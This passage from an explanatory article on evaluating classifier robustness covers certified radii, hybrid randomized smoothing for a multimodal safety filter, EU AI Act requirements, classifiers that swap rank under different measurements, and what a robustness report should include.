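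A sticker moves the image even further from the original. If it covers 20 by 20 pixels, less than 1% of the photograph, and changes each of their 1,200 colour values by half the brightness range, the ℓ2 distance is 17. People would still recognise the object, so a label change would be a failure, but the certificate doesn't rule it out. An evaluator who expects stickers or rotations has to test for them separately or use a certificate designed for them.

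### Inputs that are not only images

Many systems also read text or tables, where some entries change in discrete steps. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a safety filter that receives a picture with text. The picture and text may be harmless separately but offensive in combination, so the filter has to judge them together. An attacker can change both, and the certificate covers up to d changes to the text together with a change to the picture of up to ε in ℓ2 distance.

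Separate certificates for the text and the picture don't combine into a certificate for both. Suppose the text is one word with two possible values. The smoothing noise swaps the word 10% of the time and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture. The filter labels 95% of the noisy copies "unsafe".

| What the attacker changes | Lowest possible share of "unsafe" answers | Result |
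|---|---|---|
| The picture only | Φ(1.64 − ε/σ) | A majority up to ε = 1.64σ |
| The word only | 55% | Still a majority |
| Both | 0.1 + 0.9·Φ(−ε/σ) | A majority only up to ε = 0.14σ |

The 55% comes from the case where all the errors are in copies with the swapped word. These copies make up 10% of the original set, and the filter gets half of them wrong. When the attacker changes the word, they become 90% of the set, so errors rise from 5% to 45%, leaving 55% correct. A small change to the picture is then enough to lose the majority. The input passes both separate tests, but changing the word cuts the certified picture radius by more than 90%.

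Delattre and colleagues' theorem does the same calculation for longer texts. It ranks noisy copies by how much more likely the attack makes them. This ratio is the ratio for the text multiplied by the ratio for the picture. The calculation then finds the one threshold that matches the observed share of "unsafe" answers. The picture noise makes this easier because it breaks the ties that occur with text alone.

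The certified picture radius cannot increase as d grows, so an evaluator should ask for the radius at each d. The evaluator should also check whether the label ought to stay the same. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a filter that keeps the same label may be robust but incorrect.

### Which measurement for which question

| Question | Measurement | What has to match |
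|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker change the label? | Certified accuracy and accuracy under a strong attack | The norm and ε must cover what the attacker can do |
| How often will sensor noise cause an error? | Failure rate under noise recorded from the sensor | The noise must include correlations between pixels or readings |
| Which of two models is more robust? | Both robust-accuracy curves, over several training runs | Images, norm, verifier and time limit |
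| Does a product meet a legal requirement? | Accuracy, attack results and noise results together | The conditions in which people will use the product |

In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) also warn against using a single ε to compare models. They prefer the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example, although a mean can hide fragile inputs.

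Their motive is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They argue that resistance to adversarial examples belongs under both robustness and cybersecurity, and in 2024 they found no standard, widely applicable way to measure it. They cite a version of the Act that they call a proposal, so anyone preparing evidence needs to check the current wording and dates.

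Siedel and colleagues also point out that "certification" in this field is unrelated to official product certification. A certified radius can support a claim about robustness, but it can't show that a product complies with the law. Their method pairs an attack radius with a CLEVER score, which only estimates a lower bound, and they report that the score fell short of their expectations. A proven bound would be stronger evidence where a verifier can produce one.

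### Two classifiers that swap rank

The choice of measurement can reverse a comparison between two classifiers even when every radius is exact. Suppose 1,000 sensors monitor a machine, and all of them read 0 when it is healthy. Classifier A reports a fault when the average reading exceeds 0.01. Classifier B reports a fault when any single reading is more than 0.1 away from 0. In the table, all readings start at 0, and the noise is Gaussian and independent for each sensor.

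| Measurement | A, average reading | B, any single reading |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case radius in ℓ∞ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Worst-case radius in ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| False alarms with noise of σ = 0.03 | Below 10⁻²⁰ | 58% |
| False alarms with noise of σ = 0.05 | About 1 in 8 billion | Practically 100% |

An attacker who can change every reading slightly needs a change ten times as large to fool B as to fool A. A handles random noise far better, because positive and negative errors cancel in the average, while B fails as soon as one of the 1,000 readings strays too far. An attacker who controls a single sensor would have to move its reading by 10 to change A's answer, but only by 0.1 to change B's.

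An engineer concerned only with sensor noise should choose A. If an intruder could shift all the readings together, B is the safer choice, provided sensor noise is low enough. At σ = 0.02, B raises a false alarm in only about 0.06% of cases.

### What to report

Time-outs alone can leave a comparison undecided, as they did for Ladner and colleagues' standard and wider networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and at the other two settings tested. The lower end of each range below counts every time-out as a failure, and the upper end counts every one as a success.

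| Dataset and ε | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.5% to 36.8% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.8% to 30.2% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

The ranges overlap in both rows, so neither result shows which network has the higher robust accuracy. If a report gave only the lower figures, both comparisons would seem settled.

A useful report on a classifier's robustness would include the following:

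- A certified radius and an attack radius for each test input, in a stated norm. If they are far apart, the reader can see that the true radius is uncertain.
- Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack as curves over a range of ε, with misclassified inputs counted as failures. The average certified radius is not a substitute, because easy images can dominate it.
- The failure rate under realistic noise, with the noise distribution, the number of samples and an upper confidence limit.
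- The number of training runs with different seeds and the spread between them at each ε. Le and Cao urge researchers to publish confidence intervals for this reason.
- The number of time-outs, the time limit, and the verifier and its version. For randomized smoothing, the equivalents are σ, the number of samples, the failure probability and the share of abstentions.
- The number format, hardware, software and batch size of the classifier that people will actually run, and whether the proof allows for its rounding.
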